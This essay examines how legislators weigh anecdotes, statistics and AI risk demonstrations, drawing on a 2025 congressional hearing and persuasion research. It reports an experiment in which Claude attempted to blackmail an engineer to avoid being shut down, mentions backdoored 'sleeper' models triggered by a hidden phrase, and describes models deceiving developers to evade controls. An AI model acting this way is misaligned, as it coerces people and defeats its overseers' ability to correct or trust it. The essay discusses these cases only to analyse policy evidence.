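# How legislators use scientific evidence and vivid anecdotes, and when AI risk demonstrations change votes

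## How evidence reaches lawmakers and regulators, and what an AI risk demonstration is

Researchers study how findings, figures and stories reach elected officials and regulators, and whether they change what those officials do. At a hearing in June 2025, for example, US Representative Neal Dunn of Florida brought up an experiment in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had tried to blackmail the engineer about to switch it off. "Should I be worried," he asked the witness, "and if not, why not?"

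The witness was Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better". The experiment had caught his attention and bothered him, but that doesn't show whether it would ever change one of his votes. Scholars were already studying the gap between lawmakers' attention to evidence and their votes in the 1970s, with much older kinds of evidence.

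### Demonstrations, incidents, anecdotes and statistics

An AI risk demonstration is a test or staged showing, in a laboratory or a briefing room, in which an AI system does something dangerous or unwanted. The blackmail test is a laboratory example. The same hearing included a smaller, briefing-room example. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed Claude refusing to write a blog post that promoted eating disorders and then showed DeepSeek, a Chinese model, writing it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

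An incident is harm or unauthorised action by an AI system in the real world. The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms incidents and potential dangers hazards. Its definition of an incident, as quoted by beSpacific, covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. This is a little narrower than the everyday sense. If a model enters a computer system without permission and breaks nothing, most people would call that an incident, but under the OECD's terms it might be only a hazard.

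California law distinguishes between AI tests and safety incidents. Under section 1107 of the California Labor Code, when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, this counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the bill behind the law, the other kinds of critical safety incident all require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

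If an AI system escapes during a test and interferes with somebody's real computer, that is an incident rather than a demonstration, whatever the researchers had planned.

The other two terms describe how someone reports an event. An anecdote is evidence about one case or person, told as a story, while statistical evidence summarises many cases in numbers. For example, a story about one real-world incident that includes the victim and the date is an anecdote, but a few hundred such incidents can be counted and sorted to produce a statistic. A demonstration can be reported either way, which makes it an odd sort of evidence.

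An AI risk demonstration begins as an experiment. Researchers choose the model, write the scenario, run it (usually many times) and report what the model did and how often. If the model misbehaves in forty of a hundred runs, the forty per cent rate describes that scenario and doesn't directly measure how often the model misbehaves for ordinary users, because the researchers built the scenario to bring the behaviour out. The experiment does show that the model can misbehave under those conditions. That is more than an anecdote can usually establish beyond the case it describes, because other researchers can run the test again.

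A demonstration has generally become a story by the time it reaches a legislator. Dunn's source was Clark's newsletter, and he was unsure which company's model was involved ("I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude"). He stressed that it was an experiment, but he told it with a character, a threat and a motive, then went straight on to say that "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data. Neither he nor Clark mentioned how often the model behaved this way or how the researchers had set up the scenario. This pattern is not specific to Dunn or to AI. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) repeats a common observation that researchers tend to speak in probabilities and reason about the general case, while policy makers want definite statements and reason from particulars.

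A listener can therefore mistake a demonstration for a real incident or dismiss it as theatre. Both mistakes ignore the test conditions, which are needed to judge how much weight the result deserves.

### What officials do with research: three uses

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, supplied much of the vocabulary for this. The common short version has three terms.

Instrumental use means applying a finding directly to a decision. The National Research Council gives the example of US census counts, which a formula converts into the number of House seats each state receives. The council adds that such cases are rare.

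Conceptual use means that research changes how an official understands a problem, with no particular decision in view. Dunn's next question to Clark looks like an example. He asked whether Chinese models could go into "a sleeper mode", acting one way for six months and then another. Clark answered that Anthropic's research had shown something close to this: a developer can plant behaviour that stays hidden in a model until a trigger word or phrase appears. Dunn seems to have picked up both the worry and the term from that line of work. Weiss thought conceptual use was the more common pattern in government, and wrote in a 1977 article that officials use research more to understand problems than to find solutions.

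Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position already held. For example, an office decides to support a bill, and then an aide looks for a study to quote in the member's speech.

The three-way scheme simplifies what Weiss wrote. Her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists seven meanings, according to AcaWiki's summary. The National Research Council credits her with four types of use: instrumental, conceptual, tactical (using research to support or attack a proposal) and imposed (where a law or budget rule requires officials to use evidence). Other scholars added the symbolic category, for organisations that gather information without really intending to be guided by it. Most writers now treat tactical use as a form of symbolic use.

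In legislatures the symbolic use seems to dominate. Ouimet (2023), in *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures*, describes a systematic review of 21 studies, most of them from the United States, in which symbolic or tactical use was the type most studies observed. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed staff of US congressional committees, who said they used analysis mainly for political advantage but also took it seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular issues. She found little sign of analysis leading them to rethink a problem, and guessed that such rethinking happened elsewhere and filtered into Congress informally. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, by Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, compared ordinary congressional staff with scientists and engineers who were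 spending a year in Congress as fellows. The fellows found and handled the science more easily. Yet both groups used it more often to support policies their office had already chosen than to work out new ones, and in almost the same proportions, which suggests that the institution matters more here than scientific training.

A weakness of these studies is that they rely heavily on what staff report about themselves. The National Research Council notes that the boundaries between the different uses of evidence blur, and that the people using it probably could not draw them sharply either. An aide may believe that a study decided the matter when it only arrived at a convenient moment. Symbolic use also has some value, because once one side in a dispute argues from evidence, the other side finds it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged.

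Weiss's conditions for instrumental use, as AcaWiki sets them out, are demanding. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an answer that depends at least partly on information. The research must fit the choice, reach those people while they are working on it, be clear and firmly supported, and not run against strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect all these conditions to be met often. A demonstration of AI risk may well be clear, or at least vivid, but often there is no pending decision for it to inform.

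Weiss also saw problems with conceptual use, in which ideas seep into government over years. The ideas may be partial or wrong, and sensational findings can crowd out important ones. She called the result "endarkenment". Demonstrations are more exposed to this risk than most research, because people repeat the striking ones.

### How a US bill becomes law, and how a rule differs

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual steps and notes that many bills do not follow them in order.

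1. **Introduction.** Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, and only members can. The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject.
2. **Committee hearing.** The committee's chair chooses which bills get attention, out of far more than the committee could ever examine. At a hearing, invited witnesses speak and members question them. Hearings also serve to publicise a bill, and a bill can advance without one.
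3. **Markup.** Committee members propose and vote on changes to the text, sometimes replacing all of it, and then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely hold a markup unless they expect to win that vote.
4. **Floor.** In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide what comes up. Most bills that do come up go through a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, which needs two-thirds of those voting. Others pass by simple majority under terms that the House sets for each bill.
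5. **The Senate's 60 votes.** Senators can prolong debate to stop a bill from reaching a final vote. Ending debate against their will, a step called cloture, usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, although the final vote itself needs only a majority.
6. **Unanimous consent.** The Senate can skip much of this if no senator objects. One objection is enough to block the shortcut.
7. **Both chambers and the President.** The House and Senate must pass identical text. The President then signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

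Evidence can enter at almost any of these points, and much of it enters privately, in informal briefings that members and staff hold alongside hearings.

The law that comes out of this process is a statute. A regulation, or rule, is written by an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency under powers that a statute has given it. For most rules, the agency publishes a draft, invites public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final version with its reasons. Legislators don't vote on the rule, but the agency has to justify it. Anyone the rule harms can usually take the agency to court, where judges check whether it considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons. This is called arbitrary-and-capricious review. A member of Congress, by contrast, can vote for a bill because of a study, a story or a promise to a colleague, or for no particular reason, and no court will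 strike the law down for that. A laboratory test that is good enough for a senator's speech may therefore be far too weak to support a regulation.

### The ladder of outcomes

When researchers say that evidence "worked" on legislators, they may mean any of several things. From weakest to strongest:

| Outcome | What a researcher can record | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Emails opened, meetings held, questions asked at hearings | A little of a member's or an aide's time |
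| Stated belief | Answers in a survey or interview, remarks in public | Willingness to say it |
| Speech or bill | Floor speeches, press releases, bills introduced | One member acting alone |
| Cosponsorship | Names added to a colleague's bill | A public signature |
| Roll-call vote | Each member's recorded yes or no | Leaders who bring the bill to a vote |
| Enacted law | The statute | Both chambers and the President, or a veto override |

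Evidence that moves lawmakers at one stage often fails to move them at the next, for reasons that differ by stage. They may pay attention to evidence without believing it, because people also read closely what they plan to rebut. Even if they believe it, that may not settle what to do. At the hearing where Dunn spoke, another member, Representative Johnson, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then wanted to know how far getting safety right might put the United States' lead over China at risk. He could be sincere about the fear and still favor speed.

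A member can easily give a speech or introduce a bill without persuading anybody. Cosponsors commit themselves publicly to a bill, but a committee may later rewrite it, and most of the time it never reaches the floor.

The effect of evidence on law depends on how close a bill already is to passing and which members are persuaded, as well as how many. Suppose 48 US senators favour a bill on AI testing and a frightening demonstration wins over seven more. That would be a remarkably large effect by the standards of persuasion research, but the bill would still be five votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If 59 senators had already supported it, one convert would have been enough. Persuading a committee chair may also matter more than persuading a dozen colleagues who would never get to vote on the bill.

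The ladder can also mislead in the other direction. Legislators sometimes vote for a measure they have no view on because it is part of a larger bill they want. The House passes some bills by voice vote and the Senate passes some by unanimous consent. Neither method records how each member voted, so a study that relies on roll calls will miss any effect evidence had on those bills.

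## Anecdotes against statistics: what persuades citizens and elected officials

Representative Dunn retold the blackmail experiment as a story, without a percentage. Would a percentage have worried him more or less? Communication researchers have tested whether statistics or anecdotes persuade better for more than 60 years, nearly always on ordinary citizens. Some found that statistics do and others that anecdotes do, but much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what claim the evidence had to support.

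### Why the reviews disagree

Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, have compared statistics with anecdotes. Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 16 comparisons and concluded that statistics persuade better, according to the literature review in *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse*. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, Van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) combined 15 comparisons, some of which Allen and Preiss had also used. It found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes (what people think is true and whether they approve of it), while anecdotes had more influence on intentions (what people say they will do).

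Zebregs and colleagues argue that beliefs and attitudes depend mostly on reasoning, while intentions depend more on feeling. If so, an advocate has to decide whether she wants people to accept that a risk exists or to do something about it. But the researchers had health campaigns in mind, where people usually intend to change their own behaviour. A legislator who intends to vote for a bill also has to think about her party and her voters, so this may not apply to legislators.

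In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers to explain the mixed results. They found that whether anecdotes or statistics persuade better depends on how emotionally engaged the audience is. Anecdotes persuaded better when the message concerned a severe threat, a health issue or the reader personally, all of which raise engagement. Statistics persuaded better when engagement was lower because the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or the harm fell on other people.

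This rule doesn't settle which kind of evidence would work better for an AI risk demonstration. A model that blackmails an engineer suggests a severe threat, which favours the anecdote. But the issue isn't health and the victim is somebody else, which favours the statistic.

Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024), in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on...*, found that anecdotes are more persuasive relative to statistics when an issue feels close than when it feels distant, because people think about close things in concrete detail and distant things in general terms. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories in environmental messages raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. Statistics changed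 attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when the figures were local.

The strength of an anecdote as evidence also depends on whether the claim is general or about a particular case. If a town council argues that more expensive litter bags keep towns cleaner, one town's experience is weak support because the claim is about towns in general. Figures from fourteen towns are much stronger evidence. But if the council claims only that more expensive bags would work in Nijmegen, a good result in a similar Dutch city is decent evidence. *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse* reports that most experiments comparing stories with numbers tested general claims, which helps explain why statistics were so effective at changing beliefs.

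Many experiments also compared a story about one person with figures about a whole community, so a difference in persuasion could come from the kind of evidence or from the focus on a person rather than a community. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) point this out in *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, and their own experiment on legislators separates the two.

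### The identifiable victim

The best-known evidence that a single case can move people more than statistics comes from research on charitable giving. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. The first group gave about $2.40 on average and the second about $1.15. People who got both gave about $1.40, so adding the statistics removed most of the story's effect. Psychologists call the tendency to give more to an identified person the identifiable victim effect.

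The researchers also tried telling people about the effect before asking for money. This reduced gifts to the identified child but did not increase gifts in response to statistics.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the main parts of this work with about a thousand people and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations rather than real ones, so the two results may not directly conflict. But they also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than null ones. The original effect is probably smaller and less reliable than its reputation suggests. Legislatures have passed AI laws after named victims came forward, but this research is too weak to show that naming the victims made the difference.

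### Experiments on elected officials

Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, tested whether anecdotes or statistics are more persuasive to elected officials in Chile. About 300 of the roughly 2,700 officials he contacted took part, and 93 per cent of the participants held local posts such as mayor or councillor.

Each official read about Jorge, who had just been treated at the local public hospital. Half read that his experience was very bad and he would never go back, but that the hospital reported complaints from only about 1 per cent of users. The other half read that his experience was excellent, but that about 20 per cent of users complained. Officials then rated the hospital from 1 to 10. The average was 4.3 in the first group and 6.8 in the second, so the ratings matched Jorge's experience rather than the complaint rate.

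Cruz concludes that politicians ignore statistics when they judge a service, but the experiment shows something narrower, as he partly acknowledges. The story and the statistic pulled in opposite directions in both versions, and no group saw only one of them, so the 2.5-point gap is the story's effect minus the statistic's. The story could have been worth 2.5 points and the statistic nothing, or the story 3.5 and the statistic 1. Officials may also not have thought a complaint rate of 20 per cent was bad, since a number is hard to judge without a benchmark. Cruz cites Chilean data in which about 17 per cent of patients are dissatisfied, so an official who knew the system might have thought 20 per cent fairly normal.

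Cruz gave the same vignette to 1,325 Chilean citizens. When Jorge was happy, officials and citizens gave similar ratings. When he was unhappy, citizens rated the hospital 4.8, citizens with higher education rated it 5.0, and officials rated it 4.3. If anything, the bad story swayed officials slightly more. Cruz had not planned this comparison in advance and the differences are small, but the result does not support the idea that experience in office protects people from being swayed by anecdotes.

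Cruz's other two experiments had weaker results. In one, officials began the survey by reading either about Juan's bad experience with the tax service or about the percentage of users who complained. Later they wrote down what they remembered, and coders scored the answers from 0 (nothing) to 2 (specific). Those who had read about Juan averaged 0.79 and those who had read the percentage averaged 0.59, so both groups remembered rather little. In the other experiment, officials chose which of two news stories they would read, one about drought and one about wildfires, based on the headlines. Whether the headline quoted a victim or described the problem in general made no significant difference, and about 80 per cent picked the drought story either way.

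The difference in how well people remember stories and statistics may matter more than the difference in their immediate effects. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured people's beliefs right after they received information and again later. Over a day, the effect of a statistic on beliefs shrank by 73 per cent, and the effect of a story by only 32 per cent. At those rates, a statistic has to shift beliefs about two and a half times as much as a story at first to have the same effect a day later. Nobody seems to have run the same test on legislators, who usually vote weeks or months after they hear the evidence, and who have staff and written briefings to remind them.

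Legislators do respond to some statistics. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that vary in several ways at once so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Policymakers' recommendations depended most on the size of a programme's effect and on whether it suited the local context and was feasible. Effect size is a statistic about what a policy would achieve, which may be easier for an official to use than a statistic about how common a problem is.

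### What stories do to state legislators

In the United States, Niederdeppe and colleagues invited all 7,331 state legislators they could reach by email to a study about food deserts, poor areas without a supermarket nearby, and 496 took part. Some legislators read about Jason, a real boy in Philadelphia who was trying to lose weight in a neighbourhood with little healthy food. Others read nearly the same text about the city's children in general. Half of each group also saw a map of food deserts across the country. A fifth group read nothing. The legislators who read a story wrote down up to three thoughts, and everybody rated their support for policies such as grants to shops that sell healthy food.

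Jason's story on its own provoked the most resistance. Legislators who read it wrote an average of 0.46 counterarguments, about twice as many as in any other version, and fewer thoughts about the environmental causes it was meant to highlight. One legislator doubted that moving a supermarket would fix Jason's problem. Adding the map reduced the average to 0.22 counterarguments, the same as when the map accompanied the version about the city's children. The map made no difference to that version, presumably because a whole city's children could not be dismissed as one unusual case.

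None of the four messages, which told a story about Jason or Philadelphia with or without a map, raised average support for the policies above that of legislators who had read nothing. Legislators who wrote more counterarguments supported the policies less. Only 6.8 per cent of those invited answered, and Democrats made up 60 per cent of the sample against 43 per cent of all state legislators. If legislators who already cared about childhood obesity were more likely to take part, many of them may already have supported the policies too strongly for a message to raise their support much.

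In late 2019, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues showed US state legislators messages in favour of public investment in childcare. Their paper, *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), found that a story could reduce support. The plain argument for the policy and the combination of argument and story could also backfire, according to a summary by Evidence for Action, a US research programme. In an earlier study by members of the same team, a similar story raised support among the American public, including people who were initially least likely to agree. Winett and Niederdeppe (2022) later advised advocates that no single communication tool fits every audience.

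Officials hardly differed from citizens in the hospital experiment, but they did in the childcare experiments. The tasks were very different. Cruz asked people to judge an invented situation from a few sentences, with nothing at stake and no earlier opinion to defend. Winett and colleagues asked legislators about a policy that costs money and that many of them had already taken sides on, and officials often reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Winett and colleagues add that citizens think about childcare in terms of their own families, whereas legislators have to consider how a whole system would run, its cost and its politics. A story that helps citizens think about their families may therefore not help legislators with these questions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

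Legislators and their staff may also differ in whether they prefer data or stories. *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers* (Brownson et al., 2011) describes an experiment in which US state policymakers received one of four versions of a brief on mammography screening. Each version led with either data or a story and used either state or local figures. The researchers asked readers whether the brief was clear and credible and whether they would use it. Legislators said they were most likely to use a version that led with data, while legislative staff preferred one that led with a story. Many advocates would guess the reverse. These results reflect only what people said they would do with a brief.

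These experiments all measured only stated beliefs. None recorded whether a legislator introduced a bill or voted differently.

### Stories against a policy

Negative anecdotes seem to affect support for a policy more than positive ones do. BR-UK's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* describes an experiment in which over 300 UK citizens rated six unpopular policies, such as a tax on meat and limits on household energy use, before and after seeing evidence. Statistics showing that a policy worked did not change their ratings, and neither did favourable anecdotes. An anecdote that questioned the policy lowered both their belief that it would work and their support for it. Pairing that anecdote with a favourable statistic made the drop smaller. The preprint *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support* reports three such experiments with 901 people in total.

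This fits the Chilean result, in which the unhappy patient moved officials more than citizens. Advocates of AI regulation should not assume that the finding helps their side. A story about a chatbot that blackmails its user reflects badly on AI, but listeners still have to be convinced that a particular bill would prevent the blackmail. The UK researchers tested something closer to a negative story about the bill itself, such as one about a small company that closed because it couldn't afford the paperwork.

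Statistics protected against bad anecdotes in the UK, and the map did something similar for Jason's story in the United States. But *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse* found no such benefit among 286 residents of two Dutch cities. Residents read a letter from their council that cited another city where a price rise had kept the streets cleaner. Half the letters added that the same thing had happened in fourteen towns. These letters were no more persuasive than the others, and only some readers understood how the one city related to the fourteen. One way to reconcile these findings is that a number helps a story when readers would otherwise object that the case is unusual, but adds little when they have no such objection or don't connect the number with the story.

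### Why a persuader might choose an anecdote anyway

*Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026) shows that advocates can have reason to use anecdotes even if statistics are better evidence and audiences are rational. In its model, an advocate wants to persuade sceptical citizens to support a policy, and citizens who resemble one another can expect similar results from it. Everybody responds more strongly to a statistic than to an anecdote, which the paper calls the umbrella effect. But one person's result varies much more than an average does, so an anecdote is more likely to be very favourable, which the paper calls the wild-card effect.

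To illustrate the mathematics with invented numbers, suppose a country has fourteen groups of equal size. Each person's result from the policy is measured on a scale where sceptics expect 0 and the standard deviation, the typical spread between people, is 1. Results have a correlation of 0.9 for two people in the same group and 0.2 for two people in different groups. Citizens will support the policy if the evidence raises what they expect for themselves to 0.6.

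If the advocate publishes the national average, everybody takes it at face value, so an average of 0.6 wins the whole country. But averages don't vary much. With these correlations, the average has a standard deviation of 0.5 and reaches 0.6 only about 12 per cent of the time.

Now suppose she tells one person's story instead. Members of that person's own group apply nine-tenths of the result to themselves, so they need to hear of a result of at least about 0.67. A single result is that large about 25 per cent of the time. People in the other thirteen groups apply only a fifth of the result to themselves, so they need a result of at least 3, which occurs about once in 740 tries.

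An advocate who needs only one group should therefore tell the story, and one who needs the whole country should publish the average. The story doubles her chances with the one group even though everyone in the example reasons correctly. She could raise her chances slightly further, to about 26 per cent, by publishing an average for that group alone. Bardhi and Bobkova find more generally that an advocate who can choose how many people to average over should pick a local statistic covering somewhat more people than she needs to win over. When she needs very few people, the best statistic covers so few that it is almost an anecdote.

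The model is about citizens, but it suggests why lobbyists like to bring a case from a committee chair's own state. It also assumes that the advocate chooses the kind of evidence before she knows what it will show, while real advocates can often look through many cases and pick the best one. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) presents an economic model of this situation. The sender can't invent anything, but she can choose which true anecdote to pass on, and even a small difference between what she wants and what the listener wants can lead her to pick a very unrepresentative one. A perfectly rational listener expects this and discounts the story.

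### How much a striking transcript should count

To see how large the discount should be, suppose a model is either safe or dangerous, and researchers give it the same test many times. A safe model produces an alarming transcript in 0.1 per cent of runs, and a dangerous one in 5 per cent. A legislator sees one alarming transcript.

The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. If the researchers decided in advance to do one run and this was the result, the ratio is 5 divided by 0.1, or 50. That is strong enough evidence that someone who had put the chance that the model was dangerous at 10 per cent should now put it at about 85 per cent.

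If the researchers instead did 1,000 runs and looked for the most alarming one, a dangerous model would almost certainly produce at least one such transcript. The chance that a safe model produces none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so it would produce at least one about 63 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.63, or about 1.6. Even if the transcript is word for word the same as before, the legislator can now learn almost nothing from it about which kind of model she is dealing with.

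| Runs searched for one alarming transcript | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is dangerous, starting from 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 10% |

The listener usually doesn't know how many runs were done. Suppose one run and 1,000 runs seem equally likely to her. The correct way to work out how much more likely a dangerous model is than a safe one to produce the transcript is to average the chance of seeing it under each kind of model, then divide. For a dangerous model, the average of 5 per cent and 100 per cent is 52.5 per cent. For a safe model, the average of 0.1 per cent and 63 per cent is about 32 per cent. The ratio is about 1.7, close to the 1.6 she would get if she knew there had been 1,000 runs. Averaging the ratios for the two cases instead gives about 25, which is wrong. Big searches turn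 up alarming transcripts far more often than single runs do, so a transcript she is shown probably came from a big search.

Even a lot of trust doesn't fully solve this problem. If a listener is 99 per cent sure that there was only one run and allows a 1 per cent chance that there were 1,000, the ratio is still only about 8. A listener who hasn't been told the number of runs should therefore treat a striking transcript as weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

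Researchers can remedy this with little effort by reporting how many runs they did and how many went wrong. In 1,000 runs, a safe model should produce about one alarming transcript and a dangerous model about 50. A legislator who sees a count of 48 can be nearly certain that the model is dangerous, and one who sees a count of one can be nearly certain that it is safe in the sense used here. The number of scenarios also matters, since researchers can try many and show only the one that worked.

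This argument has two limits. First, a single transcript proves that the model can do the thing, however long it took to find, and sometimes that is the claim in dispute. Second, "safe" is only a label in this example. A model that does something alarming in 0.1 per cent of conversations, and has a million conversations a day, does it a thousand times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the alarming thing is.

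People seem to be poor at discounting unrepresentative cases on their own. In experiments described in *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse*, researchers gave readers news reports containing a percentage and a handful of individual cases that didn't match it. One report said that 33 per cent of travellers to a country fell ill, but six of the nine travellers it described were ill. Readers' estimates generally followed the individual cases. The paper also notes that readers expect a persuader to pick the most helpful case but expect a journalist to choose cases fairly. Legislators may therefore be less suspicious of a transcript they read in a newspaper than of the same transcript from a lobbyist, even if the same people selected it.

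A legislator who can't find out how many runs there were can still ask who chose which one to show. In *Communicating with Anecdotes*, a listener can be better off with a source who shares her aims but has few anecdotes than with one who has many anecdotes but different aims, because the second source has both a reason to choose an extreme case and more cases to choose from.

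## What legislative staff let through

In the US Congress, an aide usually judges a transcript or a statistic before the legislator does. A House member can employ up to 18 full-time staff, and a senator may have dozens. The two most senior aides are the chief of staff, who runs the office and advises on politics, and the legislative director, who oversees the policy aides and briefs the legislator on bills. They use what the office has heard from voters, lobbyists, think tanks and Congress's own research agencies to recommend, for example, that the legislator vote for a bill, oppose it or put out a statement.

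Aides seem to influence what members do. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) cites research showing that members who exchange more senior staff with each other behave more alike than their own characteristics would predict.

### How a finding gets into the office

Legislators probably see little of the research that voters cite in their letters. Offices log nearly every call, email and letter in a database, which sorts the messages by issue and counts how many people support or oppose a bill. Aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that these counts often feed into voting recommendations. If a computer scientist writes to her representative about a worrying experiment, the office may therefore record only that she supports an AI bill.

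A finding keeps more of its content if it reaches the aide who handles the subject, or if that aide goes looking for it. The study comparing ordinary congressional staff with visiting science fellows shows when aides look for findings. Between 2017 and 2019, Akerlof and colleagues interviewed 16 staff in depth, put structured questions to 42 and surveyed 68 fellows. All the staff worked on energy, natural resources or science. They named their five main issues, said whether the office already had a position on each and described how they used science.

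Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary for animal advocates, reports that staff used science 73 per cent of the time to support a position the office already held and 19 per cent of the time to develop a new one. For fellows the figures were 68 and 18 per cent. Research on congressional committees in the 1980s had put the share for new positions at about 17 per cent, so the low share is not a recent development. The parties fight over energy and natural resources more than over most subjects, which may have raised the share of science used to defend existing positions.

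Aides had the most trouble with science when their office had no position yet. Lack of time was a barrier for 94 per cent of them when they were working out a position, compared with 67 per cent when they were defending one. When working one out, they also struggled more to find information, to know whom to ask and to understand how researchers had presented it. Akerlof and colleagues had expected something like this, because advocacy groups are less likely to supply research on issues the parties don't fight over. Offices are therefore least equipped to use a finding when it could most easily change the outcome.

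About seven in ten aides said that perceived bias in their sources was a barrier, whether or not the office had a position. Nearly 60 per cent had difficulty explaining science to others, which is a serious handicap because most of the uses they described involved communicating it, as in floor speeches, press releases and discussions within the office. An aide who can't explain a finding in a sentence or two may not pass it on.

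Scientific training removed many of these barriers for the fellows, but 58 per cent of them said that other considerations had outweighed the science.

### How well senior staff know the voters

Over 80 per cent of the senior aides whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed in August 2016 said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. To test whether aides knew what those opinions were, the researchers asked them to estimate the percentage of people in their district or state who supported each of five policies. They then compared the answers with their own estimates, which they had built from large opinion surveys.

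The aides' estimates were often far off. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73 to 95 per cent across districts, and 91 per cent of aides underestimated it. Limits on carbon dioxide emissions had more support than 78 per cent of aides guessed. Aides from both parties also tended to underestimate support for a higher minimum wage and for spending on infrastructure. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

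Neither experience nor a close election generally made aides more accurate. On background checks, Republican aides whose bosses faced tight races did better than those whose bosses held safe seats, but even an aide who expected a two-point win was off by about 43 points.

The aides' own opinions predicted their errors. Depending on the issue, aides who supported a policy gave estimates that differed by 17 to 36 points from those of aides who opposed it. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups were also less accurate. These are correlations, and the business groups in the survey were mostly conservative, so the study can't separate the two influences.

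An experiment in the same survey suggests one way that contact could mislead aides. The researchers asked them to imagine receiving letters about a pending bill, and varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 per cent of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of local opinion, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for members of a non-profit citizens' group. Each version went to only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

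The survey reached only 101 aides in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. Democrats employed 54 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent of senior staff in Congress. But the aides' errors are too large to be explained by inaccurate opinion estimates alone. On carbon limits, where the researchers could check their method against local polls, 72 per cent of aides were wrong by more than the method's margin of error.

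The survey did not ask about AI. If aides make the same kind of mistake about AI, a legislator could hear about an alarming laboratory test, believe it and still vote against a testing law because her staff wrongly think that voters don't want one. More evidence about the danger would not correct their mistake, but a local poll might.

### Fewer experts in the building

The number of congressional staff grew quickly from the 1950s to the late 1970s, peaked in the 1980s and then fell modestly. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) reports declines in both chambers between about 2008 and 2018. *Comparing Scientists' and Non-Scientists' Use of Science in Congress* (Azma, 2024) describes a 2024 talk in which Akerlof said that members now have fewer staff in Washington, more who work on communications, and more in their districts helping individual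 voters.

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used House records from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who have the power to move a bill, and to the newest members, who have the most to learn.

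Congress also lost its own technology advisers in 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment and the office closed. Since the 1970s it had written long studies of technical questions for congressional committees, under a board of members of Congress split equally between the parties. Some members of Congress had complained that the studies came too late to help with pending decisions.

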